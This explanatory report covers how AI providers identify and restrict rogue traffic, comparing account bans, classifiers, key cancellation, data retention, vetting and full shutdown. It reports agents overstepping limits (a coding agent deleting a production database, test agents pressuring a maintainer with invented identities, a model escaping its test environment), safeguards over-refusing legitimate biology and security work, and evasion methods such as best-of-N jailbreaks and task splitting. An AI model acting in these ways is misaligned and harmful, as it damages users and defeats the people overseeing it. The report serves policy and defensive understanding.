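# Shutting down a frontier AI service to stop misuse by a minority of its traffic

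## What it means to shut down an AI service

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. Most users buy access over the internet from a provider, a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google that runs the model, and never have their own copy. Some type into a chat window. Others, mainly businesses and software developers, connect their own programs through an application programming interface (API), which carries requests from those programs to a model running on the provider's or a cloud company's computers.

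Most of these requests are for ordinary work such as summaries, translations and computer code. They come from legitimate users, meaning customers, or customers' customers, whose use is lawful and within the provider's terms. A small part of the traffic serves crimes or serious abuse, and some comes from rogue agents. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal, carrying out many steps without a person approving each one. It is rogue when it pursues something that neither its developer nor its operator intended. "Rogue traffic" covers both the criminal requests and those of rogue agents. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only bans with enough detail to analyse.

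A full shutdown withdraws a model, or the whole API, from every customer at once. Any restriction that leaves most of the service running, such as banning an account or disabling one capability, is a narrower measure. Suppose that 1 request in every 1,000 is rogue and the other 999 come from customers who rely on the service, such as a clinic whose software turns dictation into notes or a shop whose chatbot answers customers at night. A provider that can identify the rogue request in time will block it without affecting the others. If it can't, and the harm is serious, it must either let all 1,000 requests through or stop them all.

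### The path of a request

Suppose a small company sells contract-reading software to landlords. When a landlord clicks "summarise", the software sends the contract's text to the AI provider with an API key, a secret code that identifies the software company's account. As far as the provider can see, the software company is the customer. According to Anthropic's *API overview*, each key for its Claude models is tied to an organisation and a workspace, a subdivision that customers use to keep a project separate. Each response includes identifiers for both, but neither names the landlord.

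The provider can first stop a request by checking its key. If the provider has cancelled the key or closed the account behind it, the request fails before any model runs. Next come limits on volume. Anthropic limits each account's requests per minute, tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write, and by which providers bill) and monthly spending, and says this is partly to prevent misuse.

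The text then passes through a safeguard classifier, a program (usually itself a model) that judges whether a request or answer is harmful and can block it. Anthropic runs one classifier on what goes in and another on what comes out. The output classifier scores the answer piece by piece as the model produces it and cuts it off when the score crosses a threshold, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design. OpenAI's protection against biological misuse on its GPT-5 reasoning models works in two stages. A fast classifier flags worrying topics, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the response. The slower model is expensive to run, so it runs only on the fraction that the fast one flags.

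When one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a request, the customer's program receives an ordinary reply labelled "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The developer can have another Claude model take over the request automatically. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* also warns that harmless security work and useful biology can trigger these blocks. A legitimate user or request wrongly judged rogue is called a false positive. The opposite error, missing real misuse, often comes from a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

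An agent repeats this path many times. The model's answer may be an instruction to use a tool, such as running a command or opening a file. Typically the customer's software carries out the instruction and sends the result back as a new request, with the same key and through the same checks. An afternoon of an agent's work is therefore a long series of requests, and the provider can stop the work at any of them. The customer can also stop it by having its own software reject the instruction. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to review each proposed step before it runs, and to block it if no review is available.

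### One account, many people

The landlord is a customer of OpenAI's customer, and OpenAI's penalties take account of people in his position. A developer can attach to each request a "safety identifier", a code that represents one end user without naming them. If OpenAI's monitoring detects possible abuse, the company may first hold back the answer while it runs further checks. When it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks that identifier, and according to OpenAI's *Safety checks* it currently has no way to unblock one. The heaviest penalty is for the whole organisation to lose access to GPT-5. This happens if repeated high-risk requests, which bring an error and a warning email, continue past a set period, usually seven days.

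These identifiers are optional. If a firm has not supplied them, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation over suspicious cyber activity, in which case the landlord loses his contract reader because of a stranger who uses the same software.

One account can serve a very large number of people. Cursor, a code editor with AI models built in, had over 1 million daily users in December 2025, according to Contrary Research, an investor's research site. Not all of them use OpenAI's models, but those who do depend on a single contract between Cursor and OpenAI. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI gave notice in August that it would end that contract, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November. It said it doubted that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms. It cited no misuse by Cursor's users, and acknowledged that the developers among them would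 feel the decision most.

Providers also sell the same model through more than one channel. Anthropic offers Claude directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In some of these arrangements Anthropic runs the model itself, and in others the cloud company does. For example, Anthropic describes Amazon Bedrock as running entirely on infrastructure that Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, controls and operates. The safeguards still apply there, since AWS documents the same classifier refusals for requests to Claude through Bedrock. But if Anthropic closed only its own API, Bedrock customers could presumably keep using Claude, so a complete withdrawal needs the cloud company to act as well.

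### Four sources of rogue traffic

A provider that finds a harmful request has to ask who is behind it, because the right response depends on the answer.

The simplest case is a criminal using their own account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators who used Claude in an espionage campaign against roughly fifty organisations, including government agencies, schools and hospitals. Anthropic banned the accounts. Such a ban does not affect legitimate users if the provider has identified the right account, but the offender may come back under another name.

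A criminal with a stolen key is harder to deal with, because the account belongs to someone else. Anyone who holds a key can use it, and the owner pays. Unit 42, the research and incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases of what it calls "token jacking", in which thieves fed stolen keys into gray-market reselling services and ran up nearly a million dollars in charges before anyone stopped them. Anthropic found that one politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, with his requests mixed into those of the keys' owners. Such an account carries good and bad traffic at once, so the sensible response is to cancel the key and issue a new one. Banning the account would punish the victim and everyone who uses the victim's product.

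In other cases the customer is honest and the agent oversteps its instructions. In spring 2026 a coding agent in Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental firms. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent's instructions forbade destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. The same command erased the backups held with the company's cloud provider, and a 30-hour outage followed, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Anthropic, Cursor, PocketOS and the car-rental firm all stood between the model and the people at the rental desk. There is no obvious reason a classifier for crime would have flagged the command, since deleting a database is normal programming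 work.

Expert operators have the same problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst instance, according to the institute as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, an agent invented online identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that most of the behaviour came from an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5, and a few actions from one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In such cases the provider can contact the operator, who wants the agent stopped as much as anyone does and can usually stop it faster than the provider can. The UK's National Cyber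 Security Centre accordingly urged organisations in August to keep the ability to shut down their agents, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026).

The remaining case is an agent with no known operator. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous agent system carried out an intrusion from end to end at the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack left more than 17,000 recorded events, but Hugging Face did not know who had launched it or which model powered it, so it could not have told any provider which account to ban. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that a model not yet on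 sale had escaped its test environment while trying to complete a task. Closing every public API that week would probably not have stopped it, because the agent was not a customer.

### Three meanings of "kill switch"

Journalists and politicians use "kill switch" for actions of very different scale. The smallest is stopping one agent. Its operator can end the program that runs it, the provider can stop answering its requests, or someone can cancel the passwords and keys it needs to act. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from the software company Salesforce that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, and then blocks the agent's credentials. OpenAI rebuilt its own procedure for stopping agents after the Hugging Face breach. An automated monitor now alerts staff to an agent that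 appears dangerous, and they must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

Stopping one agent does not affect other customers, but someone has to know which agent to stop, and the stop has to work. Axios notes that a powerful AI system may run across many computers, with no single machine to switch off, and that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system.

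A provider can also withdraw one model, so that requests for it fail for all customers. Customers can move to an older or weaker model if their software works acceptably with it. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 under a federal directive. According to Granier's *The Kill Switch Was the Preview*, the evidence cited in the directive was a single jailbreak. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the withdrawal of a model or tool, according to DW.

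Closing the whole API is the largest step. It removes every model at once, including those nobody has misused, and leaves customers no substitute from the same provider. Withdrawing one model and closing the API are both full shutdowns, but they affect a customer with a tested replacement very differently.

### Copies beyond the provider's reach

All three switches work because the model runs on computers that the provider, its cloud partner or the agent's operator controls. They cannot fully shut down an open-weight model, because its developer has published its weights (the numbers produced by training) and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. The developer can take the files off its website but cannot delete the copies on other people's machines. The same is true of a closed model if someone steals its weights.

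Hugging Face's investigators first sent the attack log to frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, because real attack commands look the same whether an intruder or an investigator submits them. The team then ran the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Criminals can use open models too. The National Cyber Security Centre has observed attackers combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with API access from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.

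Displacement is misuse that moves to another model or provider after a block, and it reduces the benefit of a full shutdown in the example of the thousand requests. If the sender of the one rogue request can switch to an open-weight model the same evening, the shutdown prevents only the harm that the withdrawn model would have made possible beyond what the replacement can do. The other 999 still lose their service.

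## Working out which traffic is rogue

A safeguard classifier stops plainly harmful requests one at a time, but much misuse looks harmless when each request is judged alone. In April 2026 an app studio in China was using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks these personas chatted with at least 25,000 real users, who had to buy credits to keep going. Anthropic found that the studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Neither the deception nor the payments were visible in any single exchange.

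### From one request to a network of accounts

To catch misuse that single requests don't reveal, a provider looks at what an account does over time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. A classifier that judges each request alone treats every attempt as new, so the provider needs to keep the earlier attempts to detect that one customer has asked nearly the same thing 300 times.

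An account's history matters even more when the problem is a rogue agent. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. Each step may be routine, and only the order of events reveals the problem. The customer's name, payment details and location are genuine, so checking them doesn't help.

Human offenders often hold many accounts, so a provider also compares accounts with one another. Accounts that share a payment card, device, network address or daily timetable may well share an owner. Anthropic uses such metadata to find accounts that belong to reselling networks, then tries to trace each network to one organisation so that it can act against all the accounts together. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also suggests that providers should analyse the network infrastructure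 behind services that pool accounts.

Sometimes users' own prompts link their accounts to misuse. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that produced social media posts attacking American technology policy. The operators wrote prompts in Chinese and disguised their location with virtual private networks (VPNs), as many honest people do. But one group also asked ChatGPT to polish its internal work reports, which set out how to build believable personas and avoid detection by social media platforms.

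A shared IP address or a VPN is weak evidence that traffic is rogue, since everyone in an office may use the same connection, so someone has to look at the rest of the evidence. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Staff noticed that the research was to take place at a military institute and investigated further. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service.

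Other evidence comes from outside the provider. Anthropic learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. The owner of a stolen key may notice the theft before the provider does, though often only when the bill arrives. Other AI companies can also help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that offenders may use different models for different parts of an operation. The dating-app studio ran its conversations on Claude but used other companies' models to edit pictures and suggest replies, and Anthropic shared its findings with those companies.

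### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

Rogue accounts are rare, so even a good detector can flag far more legitimate accounts than rogue ones. In an invented example, a provider has 10 million accounts, and 1 in 1,000 is rogue. Its detector catches 95% of the rogue accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. Staff then review every flagged account, which cuts the wrong flags to 0.01% of legitimate accounts.

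| Illustration | Rogue accounts | Legitimate accounts | Rogue share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the detector | 9,500 | 99,900 | 8.7% |
| Still flagged after review | 9,500 | 999 | 90.5% |

The detector would wrongly flag 1% of the nearly 10 million legitimate accounts, or about 100,000, and correctly flag 95% of the 10,000 offending ones, or 9,500. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would shut out more than ten legitimate customers for each offender it caught. A full shutdown would affect about a hundred times as many legitimate customers.

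This example depends heavily on the reviewers, who must clear 99 of every 100 innocent accounts that reach them. At 15 minutes per account, reviewing the 109,400 flagged accounts would take about 27,000 hours, or a year's work for 15 people. The table also assumes that reviewers never clear a guilty account. If they wrongly cleared one in ten, the rogue share of the remaining flags would fall only slightly, to 89.5%, but 950 more offenders would keep their access, on top of the 500 that the detector missed.

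The result also depends on how rare rogue accounts are. If the true share were 1 in 10,000, the same detector and review would lead to bans on about 950 rogue accounts and 1,000 legitimate ones, so roughly half of the bans would be mistakes.

Heavy users are more likely to be wrongly flagged at least once. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 harmless request in 10,000, and its errors are independent, a customer who sends 1,000 requests a month has a 9.5% chance of at least one wrong flag that month, and a customer whose agents send 10,000 has a 63% chance. A provider that banned accounts after a single flag would lose many of its busiest customers, which is a good reason to wait for a pattern of flags.

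### What the published figures leave out

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it banned, appeals it received and bans it reversed. The series starts with its *Platform Security* (2025) and continues in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The most recent figures are in the July edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
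|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | about 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. The rise in bans could be due to more abuse, better detection, stricter rules or more users. The higher success rate of appeals suggests that Anthropic made more mistakes, but it could also mean that Anthropic reviewed appeals more generously.

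The number of wrong bans is just as uncertain. If every wrongly banned customer appealed and won, there were 42,000 of them, or 0.4% of all bans. If people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as people who did, there were about 1.2 million. The true number is probably closer to 42,000, because someone who runs fake accounts in bulk has little reason to appeal for each one. But some honest customers will have given up without appealing, and some valid appeals may have failed.

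The ban counts are even less useful for estimating how much of the traffic is rogue. Anthropic doesn't give the total number of accounts alongside them or break the bans down by reason. It bans people for harmful use but also for signing up from an unsupported location, so the same total would include a spy and a student in Shanghai who wanted help with homework.

One person or company can also control many accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, and Anthropic's terms forbid doing this with Claude. In a later campaign, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak, or around 850 per account. A small share of accounts can therefore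 produce a much larger share of traffic.

The companies' threat reports are collections of cases, so they can't be used to work out a rate of misuse. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as its most notable and novel, and says they aren't typical. OpenAI's June report covers two groups of accounts and gives no total for bans. Google says in its May report that it disables malicious accounts, but not how many. The most striking case in that report, a criminal group's exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, probably didn't involve Google's own model.

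Anthropic came closer to a proper sample when it searched 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. Even from this suspicious source, most of the efforts were ordinary civilian science, though some had clear potential for harm.

To estimate the true share of rogue accounts, a provider would have to thoroughly investigate a random sample. If 1 in 1,000 accounts were rogue, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten, but chance could easily make it five or fifteen. Investigators would also have to read the work of thousands of innocent customers, and would still miss offenders who had hidden well.

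### How rogue traffic passes for ordinary traffic

A stolen key gives a criminal free computing and cover, because the provider sees the activity under the owner's name. According to Anthropic, affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A provider checking such an account would find a real company with a real payment record. A change in behaviour may give the thief away, such as when a shop's account that used to generate product descriptions starts probing other companies' networks.

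Thieves don't always need a key. In April 2026 traffic to a public chatbot run by Vercel, a web-hosting company, rose to about ten times its normal level. Someone had found a way to use the chatbot, which answers questions about Vercel's documentation, as free access to the Claude model behind it. The requests arrived through a large number of home internet connections, so a limit on requests per address had no effect. The model's provider would presumably have seen only a good customer having a busy day. Vercel had more to go on because it could check whether each request came from a person or a program, and traffic was back to normal within 24 hours. (It sells the tool that it used.)

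Unit 42 calls the gray-market services that resell stolen access "transfer stations", and has seen one start using an exposed key within minutes. Okta, which sells login and identity software, found discounts of 70–90% on normal subscription prices. One service it examined had 881 users and openly explained that it collected accounts with free introductory credit and spread its customers' requests across those accounts.

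The methods described earlier fail on pooled accounts, because a pooled account's history doesn't belong to one person. Anthropic found an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used the account for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Anthropic's classifiers didn't block the work, since it aimed to weaken a virus and had legitimate uses.

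Many of the people who use such an account are developers who want cheaper access, and others live where the provider doesn't sell. They break the provider's terms but may do nothing worse. Some don't know they are using the model. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi.

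Fraudulent sign-ups replenish these pools of accounts. At one AI video company that offered free trials, Okta counted more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 network addresses over three years. Google has found groups linked to the Chinese state experimenting with software that creates accounts automatically. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The operator of the platform for life scientists returned within days of being banned.

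An offender can also divide a harmful task into pieces that look innocent. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports that Russian-speaking operators asked ChatGPT for coding help one step at a time after it had blocked their direct requests for malware. Looking at the whole conversation helps only if all the pieces go to the same provider. The life-science platform sent requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model, so neither company saw all the requests.

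Sometimes a user's intent is unclear even from the full picture. Anthropic describes a researcher who built a catalogue of venom toxins, and a program to improve on them, in order to develop painkillers and other drugs. The same work could produce paralysing agents. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in such fields, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is to restrict them to vetted users. Safeguards wrongly block security defenders for the same reason.

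### What it costs to see more

Vetting starts with checking who the customer is. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would require some new users to show a government identity document and take a live selfie, according to Okta. It can now demand proof of identity from existing accounts that show signs of abuse, such as reselling, and bans those that fail. These checks make bulk sign-ups more expensive, but honest customers have to hand over sensitive documents, and people without suitable papers may lose access. The checks do little about stolen keys, because the account's owner would pass. One criminal group that Anthropic tracked got past other companies' identity checks by tricking people into completing them and then taking over the verified sessions.

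Okta prefers to make accounts and keys harder to trade. It recommends that new users register with a passkey, a login credential bound to a device, and that providers replace permanent API keys with ones that soon expire. A stolen key would then have little resale value. Okta sells products that do this, but the reasoning is sound, and these measures intrude less on customers than asking for a selfie.

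Providers can also keep more of what customers write. Many businesses had zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and answers once it has processed them, so it can't look back over an account's history. From 9 June 2026 Anthropic therefore required 30 days' retention for Claude Fable 5 and its other most capable models, including when customers reached them through a cloud company. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS made Fable 5 unavailable to customers who didn't explicitly agree to share data with Anthropic.

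By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless it has flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. Thirty days would have covered the two weeks of dating-app conversations and most of the month-long campaign that ran on stolen keys, but an offender who spread the work over a year would be harder to catch.

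Banks, law firms and health companies objected, because many of them must follow rules about who may see their clients' information. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out the compromise the company reached after consulting more than 100 of them. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated systems search it for patterns of misuse. Any warnings go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable models with zero retention for internal work, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Classifiers still check each of these requests, but Anthropic presumably can't look for patterns across them.

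OpenAI had announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule. OpenAI's software looks across related interactions and reports only the type and severity of a problem to OpenAI's staff. A customer who thinks the software is wrong can show OpenAI the relevant text. OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention.

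Both systems protect honest customers' privacy, but only people who work for the customer can read the flagged text. They therefore do the human review, which cut the wrong flags from 99,900 to 999 in the illustration above. This suits a bank whose key has been stolen, since the bank wants the thief out and knows its own business better than Anthropic does. It works badly if the customer is the offender or earns money from one. The life-science platform used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and after Anthropic's bans its users went on reaching Claude through partners that had the same arrangement. The safety of zero retention therefore depends on how well the provider chooses who gets it.

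## Measures that stop short of a full shutdown

Providers can restrict a model in many ways without withdrawing it. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, contains an early list. Most research at the time dealt with testing models before release, and the paper was meant to help companies prepare for dangers that testing had missed. Its plan is based on cybersecurity, where firms decide how to respond to a break-in before one happens. The plan covers only models that the developer or a partner controls, so it excludes open-weight models.

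The framework has five levels of restriction. The developer can block particular users or serve only approved ones. It can limit how much people use the model, for example by capping requests per hour. It can restrict what the model does by filtering its answers or reducing how much text it can take in at once. It can forbid certain uses, such as those where a failure could cause serious harm, or offer a version trained for one narrow job. The fifth level is shutdown, which ranges from taking a model off the market to destroying it. Developers can combine levels, for instance by capping requests for everyone except the emergency services.

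O'Brien and colleagues also wanted developers to decide in advance which events would trigger which measure. In their example about biological weapons, the trigger is evidence that someone used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that takes the same skills to design. The company then calls an emergency meeting and decides to limit the model to approved safety-critical customers. Everyone else gets the previous generation of the model until the company fixes the problem. Mild measures such as filtering should have a low threshold and shutdown a high one, because a company that reacts strongly to every alarm will pull its model needlessly, and its staff will learn to ignore the alarms.

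Some responses have to be automatic because people are too slow. For responses that people make, the framework's example is Toyota's production line, where any worker can pull a cord to stop work. In one invented scenario, a model starts giving strange answers in the middle of the night, and an automatic limit cuts off all but essential customers when users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. The head of the night security team then shuts the model down without waking the chief executive, because the company's written plan allows it.

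O'Brien and colleagues gave several reasons why developers may hesitate to restrict a model. A restriction can break customers' products, breach contracts that don't allow for it and drive customers to a less cautious rival. An open-weight model may also soon offer the same abilities anyway. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but neither had been available long enough for many products to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues feared that companies would be slower to pull a model that had become part of other firms' software. They suggested writing restrictions into contracts, agreeing on backup systems with critical customers, paying refunds and perhaps pooling losses in a shared fund, as shipowners do. They were reasoning from incentives, since hardly any company had faced the choice.

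*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the five levels, and providers now use much of the list routinely. The main difference is that the 2023 example restricts biology after an incident, whereas Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with flagged biology, chemistry and cybersecurity requests going to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI adds safeguards to any API model it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, whether or not anyone has misused it. The thresholds for acting against customers are less public. OpenAI says it may suspend access when suspicious activity passes "defined thresholds", but its developer guidance doesn't give the numbers.

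### Ten measures compared

The table lists the measures from narrowest to broadest. Withdrawing even one model is a full shutdown, and the last row includes it for comparison.

| Measure | What it stops | Legitimate users it affects | Speed | Reversal | How misuse gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a request | One harmful answer | People whose work resembles misuse | Immediate | The user can reword the request or complain | Splitting a task into harmless-looking parts |
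| Cancel a key | A thief using that key | The key's owner, briefly | Minutes, once someone notices the theft | The owner creates a new key | Stealing another key |
| Ban an account or organisation | Everything the account sends | Everyone who shares the account or uses its product | Fast, once staff have identified the account | Appeal | New accounts and resellers |
| Slow the traffic | Misuse that needs volume, such as distillation | Heavy users, especially those running agents | Immediate | Easy: raise the limit | Spreading requests over many accounts |
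| Tighten the classifiers | More of the misuse in one field | People who work in that field | Fast | Slow, if the provider must retrain the classifier | Jailbreaks and disguised requests |
| Route doubtful requests to a weaker model | Help that only the stronger model can give | The same people, who get a poorer answer | Immediate | Automatic for the next harmless request | Jailbreaks, or making do with the weaker model |
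| Disable a capability, such as code execution | Misuse that depends on it | Everyone who uses it | Fast, once the provider decides | Easy for the provider, harder for customers who have rebuilt their software | Another route to the same capability |
| Serve only vetted customers | Misuse by strangers | Everyone outside the list | Fast to exclude people, slow to vet them | Gradual, as the list grows | Breaking into a vetted customer's account |
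| Return to an earlier version | Flaws that came in with the new version | Those who need the new version's abilities | Fast, if the old version is still running | Easy, once a fix is ready | Flaws that both versions share |
| Withdraw one model | All use through the provider and its partners | All of the model's customers | Depends on cloud partners too | Customers must move back | Other models, including open-weight ones |

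Refusals and bans work best together. In a hypothetical example, a crime takes 50 requests, and a classifier has a 10% chance of catching each one. If the provider only refuses the requests it catches, the criminal gets about 45 of the 50 answers and can reword the refused requests. If the provider bans the account at the first catch, the criminal has about a 0.5% chance of getting all 50 answers, so even a weak classifier is effective against work that takes many steps. Banning after three catches raises that chance to 11% but spares many innocent customers. The heavy user in the earlier example, with 10,000 requests a month, would have an 8% chance of a ban instead of 63%.

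A limit on requests per hour makes it much harder to copy a model's abilities by collecting millions of its answers, but it hardly affects someone who needs only one dangerous answer. In the framework's example of a rate limit, a company raises its cap and customers build agents that can run without stopping. Some of those agents carry out cyberattacks and a campaign to destabilise a government. The company restores the old cap within its existing plan, exempting critical customers, and spends several months identifying the offenders before it raises the cap again.

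A provider can disable a model's ability to run code or use other programs, which makes an agent more like a chatbot. The model can then describe an attack but can't carry it out. This protection is incomplete because the customer's own program usually runs the tools. A determined customer could have the model write its commands as ordinary text and build software to run them. Disabling tools also takes agents away from honest customers who use them.

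### When safeguards stop the wrong people

Refusal, the narrowest measure in the table, blocked Hugging Face's defenders during an emergency in July 2026, when Claude Opus and Fable rejected their attack logs, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The defenders turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, and it reconstructed the intrusion in hours, where the company would normally have expected days. Because the model ran on the company's own machines, the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company.

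Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it, and says the episode is no argument against safeguards on commercial models. That is reasonable, but Hugging Face hosts AI models, so it had the hardware and staff to switch within days. A hospital or small shop under the same attack might have had neither. Vetted access could solve the problem, but only for organisations that apply before an attack, since few victims will have time to apply during one.

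Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, including ordinary health questions, choosing to block legitimate users for a while. It said at launch that its safeguards as a whole affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the effect was uneven. Someone summarising contracts would rarely notice the safeguards, while a biologist lost almost all of the new model's help in their own subject. Opus 4.8 answered the blocked requests instead, which is better than a refusal.

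Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends launching with a strict biology classifier because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. It also shows why tightening a classifier is quicker than loosening it. To let harmless questions through, staff rewrote the rules defining forbidden content, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. The update came in August, about two months after launch, and cut biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development. Anthropic gives the example of the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom, research that a filter strict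 enough to stop a poisoner could easily have blocked.

Programmers have had similar trouble, because securing software looks like attacking it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company's coding agent, Codex, sends suspicious traffic from the GPT-5.3-Codex model to the less capable GPT-5.2, and that repeated flags can move an entire account to the weaker model. Vaughan, who keeps a blog about Codex, points in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) to dozens of reports from developers who say this happened during legitimate work. Vaughan's *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026) lists the tasks that set off warnings, including checking how a program stores its passwords, assessing a known flaw in a software component and writing a test that feeds a program random input. Vaughan (2026) reports that one version of Codex blocked so much ordinary development that an emergency rollback followed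 within four days.

Dozens of complaints can't establish how often such mistakes happen. OpenAI expects its safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gives no figure. A benchmark measures the effect better. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that when Fable 5 returned to the market with a stricter cybersecurity filter, it solved 54.8% of the problems in a software-engineering test, about 10 points fewer than in June. Opus 4.8, which answered the blocked requests, scored 45.3%. The filter therefore removed about half of the newer model's advantage for coding customers, although none of the test's problems was an attack on anyone. Mercor found almost no change on professional work outside software.

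Anthropic later reduced these errors. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1, released in September, would interrupt some users' sessions for cybersecurity reasons about 60% less often. One founder whose company routes requests between AI models told Axios that his customers had been trying to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Opus 5, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin around Fable 5.1's stronger hacking skills.

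A provider can also restrict a model without telling the user, which is harder for attackers to detect. Fable 5 launched with hidden limits on requests to help develop other frontier language models. Anthropic explained on its developer account, which Willison quotes, that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people probing for a way past it. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, and so catch fewer innocent requests. But an honest user cannot tell why the model is performing badly, and so cannot appeal or decide to use something else. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It made the limits visible and warned that this might cause more false positives.

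### Access for vetted customers

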